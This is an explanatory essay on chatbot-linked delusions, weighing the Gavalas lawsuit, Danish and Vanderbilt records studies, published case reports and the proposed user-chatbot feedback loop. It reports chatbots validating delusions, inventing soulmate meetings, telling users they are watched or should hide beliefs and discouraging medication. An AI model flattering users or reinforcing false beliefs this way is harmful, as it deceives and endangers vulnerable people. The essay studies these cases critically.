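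Lack of sleep can act much faster than stress. Healthy volunteers kept awake long enough start to misperceive things and grow suspicious, and they usually recover after sleeping. Insomnia is also one of the most common early signs of psychosis, so when a patient has been awake for three nights, it is often hard to tell whether the sleeplessness or the psychosis came first. Nobody has published anything about how Gavalas slept. The number of messages is a poor guide, since even his busiest day with Gemini could have left time for a night's sleep.

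Amphetamines and cocaine can make a person with no earlier illness intensely paranoid within days, and prescribed stimulants occasionally do the same. Heavy use of strong cannabis is associated with a higher risk of psychosis, though researchers disagree about how much of the increase the drug causes. Both kinds of drug use are common among first-episode patients. Pelizza and colleagues recorded substance misuse in 40% of those with no earlier psychiatric contact. In South London, among patients who had not been to the clinic and whose cannabis use was on record, half used it. There is no public evidence that Gavalas took any drug, but given these rates, a doctor who saw him in September would have asked about drug use and probably ordered a urine test. Medical examiners in Florida investigate suicides and commonly test for drugs, but none of the press accounts reports a result.

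His family's psychiatric history is also unknown, and Joel's published remarks do not mention it. Having a parent, brother or sister with schizophrenia raises a person's risk several times over, although most people who develop the illness have no such relative. There is also no report that any clinician examined Jonathan that autumn. People who describe him as delusional are judging from a chat log and two drives to Doral.

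### Was he already becoming ill?

If Gavalas was an ordinary man under strain, he should have been functioning more or less normally when he started using Gemini, and in several ways he was. He was running a company day to day and talking with his father about expanding it. His first reaction to the voice mode was also sane. Many first-episode patients are doing much worse by the time they reach a doctor. About half of those in Parma were neither working nor studying, and in South London 65% of those who had not been to the early-detection clinic were unemployed. Both groups were younger than Gavalas on average, though, and presumably few of the patients had a father who owned a company where they could work.

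The word "ordinary" is the weak point. An arrest, a lost marriage and missed mortgage payments within a few months are a lot for anyone, and calling him a normal guy going through a divorce understates the strain.

The argument that an illness had already begun rests on events in the same months. By the middle of March his driving licence had expired. He missed court dates, and the mortgage went unpaid. By the end of September he had resigned, without much explanation, from a company he had helped to build. A psychiatrist who heard that all this had happened to a capable man of 36 in a single year would at least wonder about a prodrome, the period of early changes that can precede a psychotic illness.

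Each of these things has a more ordinary explanation. People forget to renew licences. Couples who are separating often stop paying for a house that neither expects to keep, and the records show that both of them stopped. A man who is ashamed or afraid of a charge may stay away from court. The resignation came after weeks of messages about Xia, so it cannot show what state he was in before them. More importantly, nobody has reported any psychotic symptoms from before August, such as a voice, a strange belief or an unreasonable suspicion. Withdrawal and neglected paperwork are common in a prodrome, but also in depression, heavy drinking and a bad divorce.

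Ajnakina and colleagues call an onset gradual if psychosis appears one to six months after the first noticeable change in behaviour, and insidious if it takes longer. If Gavalas's first change was the romance with Gemini in August, his onset was gradual and the chatbot was involved from the start. His onset was insidious if the first change was the neglected licence in March, about five months before Gemini was involved. The published facts don't settle which change should count as the first, so people can easily choose the one that fits their existing view of chatbots.

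The evidence so far shows that Gavalas was under severe strain, but not whether he had an underlying vulnerability. Even if he did, Gemini's role would remain an open question, because a chatbot can harm someone who was already at risk, perhaps more easily than someone who wasn't.

The most useful evidence would come from the first seven months of 2025, including texts and emails from before 12 August, what his colleagues saw and any visit to a doctor. His wife could probably say more than anyone about how he slept, what he took and whether he had ever talked like this before. So far, her only public account is the police record of what she said about one night in January.

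## What did the Danish psychiatric-records study find?

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who warned about chatbot-linked delusions in 2023, later led what seems to be the first published search of medical records for signs of such delusions. He and two colleagues in Aarhus, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, posted a preprint in November 2025 and published the study in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in February 2026. Among nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, they found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

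### Searching ten million notes

The records came from the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care for about 1.4 million people. Staff entered more than ten million clinical notes between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched these for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, including "ChatGBT" and "chatboot". They collected the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people most often mistype its name. Petrova (2026) describes the search in *AI and mental health*, on the news site PsyPost.

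The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read the notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to the patient's symptoms, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The notes were written by staff and were not transcripts of the patients' chatbot conversations.

Of the 38 patients with possible harm, the largest group was the 11 whose delusions seemed to have worsened. Six had suicidal thoughts that seemed to have worsened, or had asked a chatbot about self-harm. Five had eating disorders and used chatbots to fixate on calories. The remaining patients, at least 16, included a few whose manic episodes grew worse and some with obsessive-compulsive disorder who used a chatbot compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts.

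This is a broad definition of harm. A chatbot that tells a frightened patient he is under surveillance contributes to his illness. But a patient with anorexia who counts calories with ChatGPT could probably have done the same with a phone app, and someone who asks about self-harm is presumably already thinking about it. Only the 11 patients whose delusions worsened, and perhaps some of those with mania, could be said to have had chatbot-linked delusions.

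The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or finding company when they were lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Psychiatric staff mostly write about problems, and patients have little reason to mention it when ChatGPT helps with something like a recipe, so these numbers don't show that chatbots harm slightly more patients than they help.

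### Why the true number could be higher or lower

Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the researchers could find only cases in which the subject came up and somebody wrote it down. The count is therefore too low, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that the study had found "only the tip of the iceberg". The search terms lowered it further, because the search would have missed a note that a patient believed he was married to Gemini unless the note also contained the word "chatbot". The study period also began shortly before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any patients can have been using a chatbot, so 38 in 54,000 understates the rate among patients who used one.

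Other weaknesses make the count too high. The study had no comparison group, such as similar patients who did not use chatbots. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder often flare up without an obvious trigger, and some of the 38 would probably have got worse anyway, as the researchers acknowledge.

Knowing that the chatbot use came before the crisis would not settle whether it caused the crisis. A woman at the start of a manic episode sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to discuss them at four in the morning, when only a chatbot may be available. Her psychiatrist later hears that she spent every night for a week on ChatGPT and then became ill, although the mania began first.

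The reviewers' expectations may also have raised the count. Both worked with Østergaard, who had predicted such cases, and they knew what they were looking for. Reading the notes independently protects against one reviewer's carelessness, but not against a shared expectation.

Nobody knows how these errors balance out. The iceberg comparison is a reasonable guess about unrecorded cases, but it depends on the 38 recorded ones being real. If half of the 38 would have got worse anyway, and staff recorded only one real case in ten, the true number would be 190. Other plausible assumptions would put it below 38 or above a thousand.

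Notes describing possible harm became clearly more frequent over the study period. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff. More patients were presumably also using chatbots, so the number of these notes would have risen even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

### Everyone in the study was a patient

The researchers asked whether chatbots had made psychiatric patients worse, so their findings are almost no help in judging whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill. If Gavalas's family is right that he had no psychiatric history, the 54,000 patients in the study would not have included someone like him.

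The records could include people who had been well until recently, since the region's services cover emergencies and a person having a first psychotic episode becomes a patient on arrival. But neither Petrova nor Aarhus University reports how many of the 38 patients were in a first episode. Østergaard directs his warning to people with a severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He also says that a chatbot's validation is dangerous for someone who is still developing a delusion, which might describe Gavalas in August 2025. His claim is a sensible inference from how chatbots behave, but the 38 patients are evidence for it only if some of them were at that stage.

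The study could still be indirectly relevant to Gavalas's case. If a chatbot can worsen a diagnosed mental illness, it can presumably worsen an undiagnosed one, but nobody has shown that Gavalas had an undiagnosed illness.

### How the press linked the study to Gavalas

The Danish study came out in February, and Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March. Fortune covered the lawsuit on 5 March (Angelo, 2026, *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*) and the study two days later (Gioino, 2026, *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*). Gioino also mentioned a chatbot that had allegedly told a man to commit a "mass casualty" attack at a major airport.

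She was clearly referring to Gavalas, but she did not name him or mention that his family says he had no history of mental illness. Readers would naturally have assumed he was an example of what the Danish researchers had found. She also dated the event to "this week", although he had died five months earlier and only the lawsuit was that recent.

Gioino overstated the results too. She wrote that a "very high percentage" of the cases involved reinforced delusions and manic episodes, but worsened delusions accounted for 11 of the 38, or 29%. She also reported that chatbots had relieved loneliness in "only 32" of nearly 54,000 patients, but those 32 included people who had used chatbots for other purposes, such as understanding their symptoms. If the benefits are measured against all 54,000 patients, the harms should be too, and 38 is a similarly small share.

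Other coverage presented a possible link as a cause. Dupré wrote that chatbots "appeared" to worsen symptoms, but her article's headline said they can cause mental illness to get worse. After the results, she referred to press reports of delusions in people with no psychiatric background. The Danish study does not support those reports, though they may well be accurate.

OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the most exaggerated account of the study. It states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Aarhus University's announcement had said that the study did not document a direct causal relationship, and the outcomes Petrova lists include no deaths.

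### Østergaard's call for regulation

Østergaard wants mental-health staff to ask patients about their chatbot use, and he wants governments to regulate chatbots. Companies currently decide for themselves whether their chatbots are safe enough, which he calls "simply too risky". He compares this with social media, which countries began to regulate only about 20 years after it spread around the world. According to Petrova, his team also suggests that developers add features that detect signs of psychosis and direct users to professional help.

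The advice to clinicians is easy to accept even on weak evidence, because asking patients about chatbot use takes little effort. If staff recorded the answers, later studies would miss fewer cases.

The argument for regulation is harder to judge. Governments often restrict a product before anyone has proved that it does harm, and drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. But a regulator can't estimate from 38 uncertain cases how much harm a rule would prevent, or how much it would harm patients who find chatbots useful. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, told Gioino that most people who should be in mental-health care are not, and that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped. The Danish study did not include people outside psychiatric care, so it can't show how much chatbots have helped them.

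The Danish figures fit the experience of John Torous, who read the news and expected a wave of such patients but never saw it, according to the Harvard Gazette. The 38 cases amount to about one recorded patient a month across a region, so a busy psychiatrist could easily go years without seeing one.

### A similar search in Tennessee

Unlike Torous, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI and decided to search their records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are particularly useful because they include whether each patient was having a first psychotic episode.

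The search covered 215,712 patients who received mental-health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, which left 73. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the other 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. The Danish study found worsened delusions at a roughly similar rate, in 11 of nearly 54,000 patients.

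Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients whose chatbot use was harmless and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. Chatbots supply answers at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" because what is happening to them is confusing.

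Her explanation is plausible, but the difference may partly reflect what psychiatrists ask about. They ask new patients in detail about the preceding weeks, so heavy chatbot use is likely to come up, but they may mostly discuss medication with someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years. Age does not explain the gap between users who were harmed, whose median age was 27.5, and those who were not, whose median age was 29.

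A first psychotic episode is also different from a first psychiatric problem. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. At least 13 of the 17 in a first episode must therefore have had outpatient treatment, perhaps for depression or anxiety, and at most 3 of the 28 can have had no psychiatric history at all. (The true number could be higher if the records include treatment from early in the same episode.)

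In Parma, by contrast, most first-episode patients had never seen a mental-health specialist. Chatbots may mainly harm people who already have psychiatric problems, or the Vanderbilt search may have found more of these people because a hospital has fuller notes on patients it already knows.

The researchers also classified the 28 cases using the typology proposed by Flathers, Roux and Torous. They considered the chatbot an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases and the object of the delusion in 6. They called it a catalyst, meaning that it had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only 3. So in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes, they did not think a chatbot had made a healthy person ill.

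That judgement is difficult to make from notes. Augustin and colleagues point out that most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, so it is often unclear whether a psychosis is new or an undiagnosed illness has become worse. The Vanderbilt raters agreed on 83% of their classifications, but they could have agreed on wrong ones, and nobody has clinically validated the system they used. They assigned no cases to the co-author category, in which patient and chatbot develop a harmful story together, but they may have missed some because such cases would be hard to recognise without reading the conversations.

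Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which critics later attacked for sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their design cannot establish causation. More than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use was growing quickly during those years.

South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a planned study of anonymised records that will examine whether chatbot use seems linked to the development of psychotic symptoms as well as to their worsening. Like the Danish study, it will depend on what clinicians happened to write down and will miss people who never reach psychiatric care.

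## Have people with no earlier psychosis become delusional while using chatbots?

Yes, psychiatrists have published several such cases since 2025, and journalists have reported many more. Most of the patients in the detailed clinical reports had another psychiatric diagnosis, had taken drugs or had hardly slept for days. One Danish student's doctors found none of these, and his case is probably the closest to the Gavalas family's account of Jonathan.

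### An American woman with other diagnoses

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms A", who had never been psychotic or manic. But her records listed major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and ADHD, and she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. If a newspaper reported only that she had no history of psychosis, many readers would wrongly conclude that she had no history of mental illness.

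After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, Ms A started using GPT-4o. She asked it routine questions, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night giving ChatGPT details about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". When she became more convinced, it told her she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and certain that ChatGPT was testing her.

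Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. The diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both of her earlier drugs. She also went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had it act as her therapist. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days without persistent delusions.

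By the time she relapsed, ChatGPT had switched her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This suggests that she was vulnerable to delusions when she lost sleep and took a stimulant, even without much encouragement from a chatbot. However, her second set of delusions drew on the story about her brother that she had developed with GPT-4o. Those earlier conversations may have given her a belief that another night of poor sleep was enough to revive.

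After reading the first chat log, Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had helped form her delusions as well as being their subject. OpenAI responded by pointing to her lost sleep, her medication and her description of herself as prone to "magical thinking", according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. Both explanations can be true, because a chatbot's encouragement may do the most harm to someone who is already short of sleep and taking a stimulant.

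### A Danish student with no known history

The best evidence that a chatbot-linked delusion can develop in someone with no psychiatric history is *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), a case report that Østergaard co-wrote. The patient was a man in his twenties finishing a master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He had friends, a girlfriend and a close family, but he was under strain. One relative was dying, both his parents had recently learned they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

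About three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen. Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd". He thought he could predict the stock market and thereby protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him.

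His family first noticed a change eight weeks before the admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He later spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. After he contacted several politicians to offer his help, his family took him to hospital. He agreed to stay but soon wanted to leave, and staff detained and sedated him against his will.

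He left on the fifth day, and later admitted that he had still been psychotic and had known what to say to get out. His doctors prescribed an antipsychotic, but he never took it. Three weeks after leaving, he had no delusions. At three months he had graduated but was full of self-doubt, and at seven months he had no symptoms and was working full time.

His doctors had examined him, heard from his family and read the whole chat log, so they knew far more about him than anyone has published about Gavalas. His smartwatch had recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, which makes sleep loss a weaker explanation for his illness than for Ms A's. But the tests listed in the report do not include a drug screen, so the conclusion that he had not taken drugs seems to rest on what he told his doctors.

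He could still have fallen ill without ChatGPT. His final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Mania often begins in the late teens or twenties, and many people who develop it have no close relative with the illness. Uploading 200 pages of his diary might have made him ill, or it might have been an early sign that he was already becoming manic. Seven months is also too short to tell whether he has bipolar disorder. If he has another episode without using a chatbot, ChatGPT will seem less important to the first one.

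*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened without ChatGPT. But its authors also "fully agree" with the patient, who is certain that he would not have become ill without it. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, and Østergaard had been predicting such cases since 2023.

The doctors almost missed ChatGPT's role. The patient mentioned it in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after his discharge, he read an article in Weekendavisen about chatbot-linked delusions, which said the newspaper had found no Danish cases, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that, and it also settled the diagnosis. A search of medical records like the one in Aarhus might have found only a passing mention of ChatGPT in his notes.

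### Other published cases

The London patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* also had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. But he had taken a large amount of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He was in his thirties, with gambling debts and stress at work. In long conversations with GPT-4o, he became convinced that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but when he asked what mania was, it suggested that he was unlikely to have it because people with mania usually lack insight.

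The patient refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department, partly because ChatGPT had advised against it. Doctors then detained him, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks in hospital and recovered during a later six-week stay, taking no antipsychotic for the last part of it. His psychiatrists, Shah and Morrin, consider his drug use the more likely cause and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. The patient described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

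*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who went a week without sleep and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers and that someone she liked returned her feelings. She also had earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression, a family history of mood disorder, a probable viral infection and a habit of drinking energy drinks. Her mania cleared up within three weeks of treatment at home. About two months after her first hospital visit, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. If the report had been written before the depression appeared, readers might have blamed the chatbot more.

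Sometimes the psychosis clearly comes first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already finding coded messages in online media when he entered a clinic for first-episode psychosis. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after treatment had started. The chatbot still seems to have harmed him. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reports that it supported his fear of his tablets and that he stopped taking them. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, limited the harm from his chatbot use and helped him rebuild his social life.

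Abesadze and colleagues also list a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who became paranoid and hallucinated after using information from a chatbot to replace his table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic. The causal chain is unusually clear, but bromide poisoning produced the psychosis, so the case provides little evidence about whether conversation can make someone delusional.

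Doctors diagnosed mania in the student, the drug user and the girl, and suspected it in Ms A. Their heavy chatbot use may therefore have been partly a symptom of mania. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident in San Francisco who co-wrote Ms A's case report, told UCSF Magazine about a patient whose frequent showering is an early sign of mania rather than a cause of it. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says "we don't know for sure".

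The Vanderbilt records suggest a wider mix of illnesses. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, Bergson and colleagues found that seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, seven had schizophrenia and eight had an unspecified psychosis. None had delusional disorder, perhaps because people with that illness often see no need for a psychiatrist.

### Cases reported by journalists

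Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the conversation convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient. He was sceptical at first because he had not finished high school, but ChatGPT told him this gave him a unique perspective. He contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them.

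Nobody replied, and Brooks began to doubt the claims. He took them to Gemini, which eventually told him that they were impossible. A few months later, Gemini told Gavalas that federal agents were following him. It may have been more helpful to Brooks because he brought it finished claims to check, whereas Gavalas had been developing a story with it for weeks.

Brooks told NPR that he had no history of mental-health problems. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* says the same, and adds that he had used ChatGPT for advice during his divorce. No published clinical assessment confirms his account, and his past may matter in court because he is suing OpenAI. It is also unclear whether he was psychotic. He gave up his belief when the evidence went against it, which people with firm delusions rarely do. He may have been more like someone deceived by a confident fraud,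 since he did not know enough mathematics to check the claims.

Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in California, was using ChatGPT for her scripts in the spring of 2025 when it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) reports that she was soon talking to it for more than ten hours a day. ChatGPT told her when and at which beach she would meet her soulmate. She waited there on 27 April until after sunset, but no one came.

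ChatGPT then briefly dropped its persona, Solara, and apologised for leading her to expect a real meeting. But it soon returned to the persona, told her that her soulmate had not been ready, and later arranged a second meeting at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May. When no one came there either, she confronted ChatGPT. It admitted misleading her twice, and she stopped believing it. Gavalas also went to two places where Gemini's predictions failed, but in the published excerpts Gemini blamed an enemy both times and never admitted making up the story.

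Bond does not say whether Small had a psychiatric history, though news coverage often groups Small with people who were previously healthy. Small already believed in past lives, and she describes thinking that "maybe this could be true", which is weaker than the conviction psychiatrists look for in a delusion. She worked through the experience with a therapist and still uses chatbots, but makes them return to "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

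Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, was much more clearly ill. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, describes how he talked for hours about God and quantum mechanics with Grok, xAI's chatbot. He stopped sleeping and saw lines of code in front of his eyes when he went for walks. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property to force someone to assess him, and doctors detained him that day. He has since recovered, and his doctors now attribute the episode to his long conversations with Grok.

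Like Ms A, Jim had a long psychiatric history but no earlier psychosis. He had also never been manic before. He had been diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, had smoked cannabis from the age of 13 and had been addicted to heroin in his twenties.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, is sometimes mentioned alongside these people, but his past was probably more troubled. Abesadze and colleagues list an unnamed 56-year-old man whose details match Soelberg's case. The man's persecutory delusions ended in a homicide and suicide, and his history included harmful drinking and an earlier suicide attempt.

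### Collections of cases

The New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists about their patients' chatbot use, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with a chatbot. Some of the seven had no earlier mental illness, but Becker's does not say how many. A forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and found that a chatbot had intensified the delusions of two. Clinicians who have seen such a patient are more likely to answer a reporter's questions, so these replies can't show how often the average clinician sees one.

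The Human Line Project is a support group for people harmed by chatbots and for their relatives. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, helped found it after a relative spent three weeks in hospital, convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. He searched Reddit for similar stories. He told NPR that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and about ten replied, with six of their cases involving a death or a hospital stay. Pulitzer Center reported that the group had collected 376 self-reported cases by April 2026, and Hiru News reported 414 from 31 countries by May.

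People who recovered quietly have little reason to post on Reddit or fill in the group's form. Those who already had a diagnosis may also be less likely to blame the chatbot, so the group's members may have been healthier beforehand than chatbot users with delusions in general. Even if most members had no psychiatric history, that would not make them unusual, since most first-episode patients in Parma had never seen a specialist either.

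News reports cover an even narrower selection of cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These figures count articles, so a widely covered death is counted several times. Some of the searches also included the word "suicide", which must have raised the share of articles reporting one.

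Only one of the 61 articles drew mainly on police or medical documents, so when the press reports that someone had no history of mental illness, the source is usually that person, a relative or a lawyer. Specialists then repeat the claim. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who include psychiatrists, summarise press reports about "Allyson", a 29-year-old who came to believe that a spiritual "guardian" was her true partner, and describe her as having no previous psychiatric history.

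Adding these collections together would count some people more than once. Ms A is in both the Journal's article and Abesadze and colleagues' table, and a woman who matches her in every detail appears in the Times survey. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients may be among the 28 in the hospital's own study. The 35 "reported cases" that Abesadze and colleagues refer to are publications, including opinion pieces, a survey of Chinese students and Chung and colleagues' review.

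### How quickly the episodes began and what ended them

The episodes developed at very different speeds. Ms A was hospitalized about two nights after her first question, but she was already exhausted when she began. The Danish student's beliefs took about four weeks to form, and Brooks's episode lasted roughly a month. The seven weeks between the "kind of creepy" remark and Gavalas's first drive to Doral were therefore not unusually short. Most of these people began with ordinary tasks and moved on to personal or philosophical questions.

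There is little direct evidence that stopping chatbot use cures the delusion. The London patient improved while his care plan banned ChatGPT, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and begun olanzapine. The Danish student kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs, yet his symptoms eased within days. Ms A relapsed after she went back to ChatGPT, but her psychiatrist had also changed her medication. Banning the chatbot during an acute episode is still sensible, because it removes a source of agreement with the delusion and gives the patient a better chance of sleeping.

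People who were not clearly psychotic often gave up their beliefs after something outside the conversation contradicted them. Officials did not reply to Brooks and a second chatbot contradicted him, and Small found an empty bookshop. James, a man from upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, a plan much like Gavalas's mission to free Xia. He told NPR that he recognised his own story in a newspaper article about Brooks. Adam Hourican, a 50-year-old father in Northern Ireland, had armed himself with a hammer after conversations with Grok. Futurism says he had no history of psychosis. He too began to recover after reading about other people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. Such articles had already appeared when Gavalas died in October 2025, but nobody has reported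 whether he read one.

Giving up the belief can itself be dangerous. Brooks felt deeply ashamed and had suicidal thoughts afterwards, and Small sobbed in her car after the first failed meeting. Relatives may need to stay close for some weeks, even if they are relieved that the belief has ended.

### What clinicians ask and relatives can notice

Clinicians increasingly recommend routinely asking patients about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues call for this in psychiatric appointments, and Carroll's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports similar advice to therapists in the journal JAMA Psychiatry. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, how often and for what purpose, and how this affects work and relationships. If someone had asked the Danish student these questions in the emergency department, his doctors could have read the log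 months earlier.

Shah and Morrin also recommend that doctors consider restricting chatbots during an acute psychosis. They acknowledge that this limits a patient's legal right to receive information. They justified the ban in their own case because the patient could not make a sound decision about using ChatGPT, and because the ban was temporary and they kept it under review.

Sarma's group is developing a screening questionnaire, based partly on questions psychiatrists ask about gambling. It covers whether people are honest with others about their chatbot use, have tried and failed to stop, prefer the chatbot to family and friends, believe it over human experts or think it is conscious. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that one yes need not mean trouble, but a combination may be a cause for concern. Pierre and colleagues single out two warning signs: using a chatbot in place of human company and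 treating it as a godlike intelligence.

Relatives usually can't see the messages, but in several of these cases they noticed changes in the person. The Danish student was unusually elated and talkative, and Jim stopped sleeping and started calling Grok "he". A sudden plan to save the world, or new secrecy about hours spent online, would also be a reason to ask what the chatbot has been telling the person. Someone who has barely slept for several nights and is acting on such a plan needs an urgent medical assessment, whatever part the chatbot played.

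Families can easily misread these signs. Jim's relatives encouraged him to use his laptop because it was the only thing that kept him still. He had told them what he was learning from Grok, but they did not suspect that the chatbot might be making him ill. Joel Gavalas heard his son say that AI can be real and later saw him resign without a proper explanation, but had no reason to connect the two until he found the log.

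## How can a conversation with a chatbot build a delusion?

Most explanations of chatbot-linked delusions involve a feedback loop in which the user and the chatbot each push the other's next message a little further from reality. Nobody has observed such a loop under controlled conditions, because trying to make a volunteer delusional would be unethical. The evidence comes from computer simulations, brief experiments with healthy people, and chat logs that users donated after they had come to harm.

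### The proposed loop

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her team went to lunch without her and that she thinks they want her gone. The chatbot replies that her worry makes sense and adds that people often leave a colleague out of informal meetings before a dismissal. Both messages stay in its context, so when she mentions the next day that her manager closed his door as she walked past, the chatbot links the door to the lunch. It is mostly repeating her own suspicion with a few additions, but to her it looks like a second opinion from someone who has spotted a pattern. She writes her next message with more certainty, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with.

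A friend might also say the wrong thing, but friends get bored, go to bed and sometimes know the people involved. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Gioino that people with delusional disorder had never before had somebody who "constantly reinforces them".

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) named the loop after a rare psychiatric condition in which two close people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They argue that the loop arises from ordinary tendencies of both users and chatbots. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, and they usually underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. Chatbots adapt to whatever the user has written so far and sound confident whether or not they are right. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because many of them already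 form firm beliefs on very little evidence.

Two of the nine authors declare jobs at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper appeared online in July 2025, a month before Gavalas started using Gemini. The idea was therefore already circulating among people who worked for Google, though that doesn't show that anyone responsible for Gemini had read the paper.

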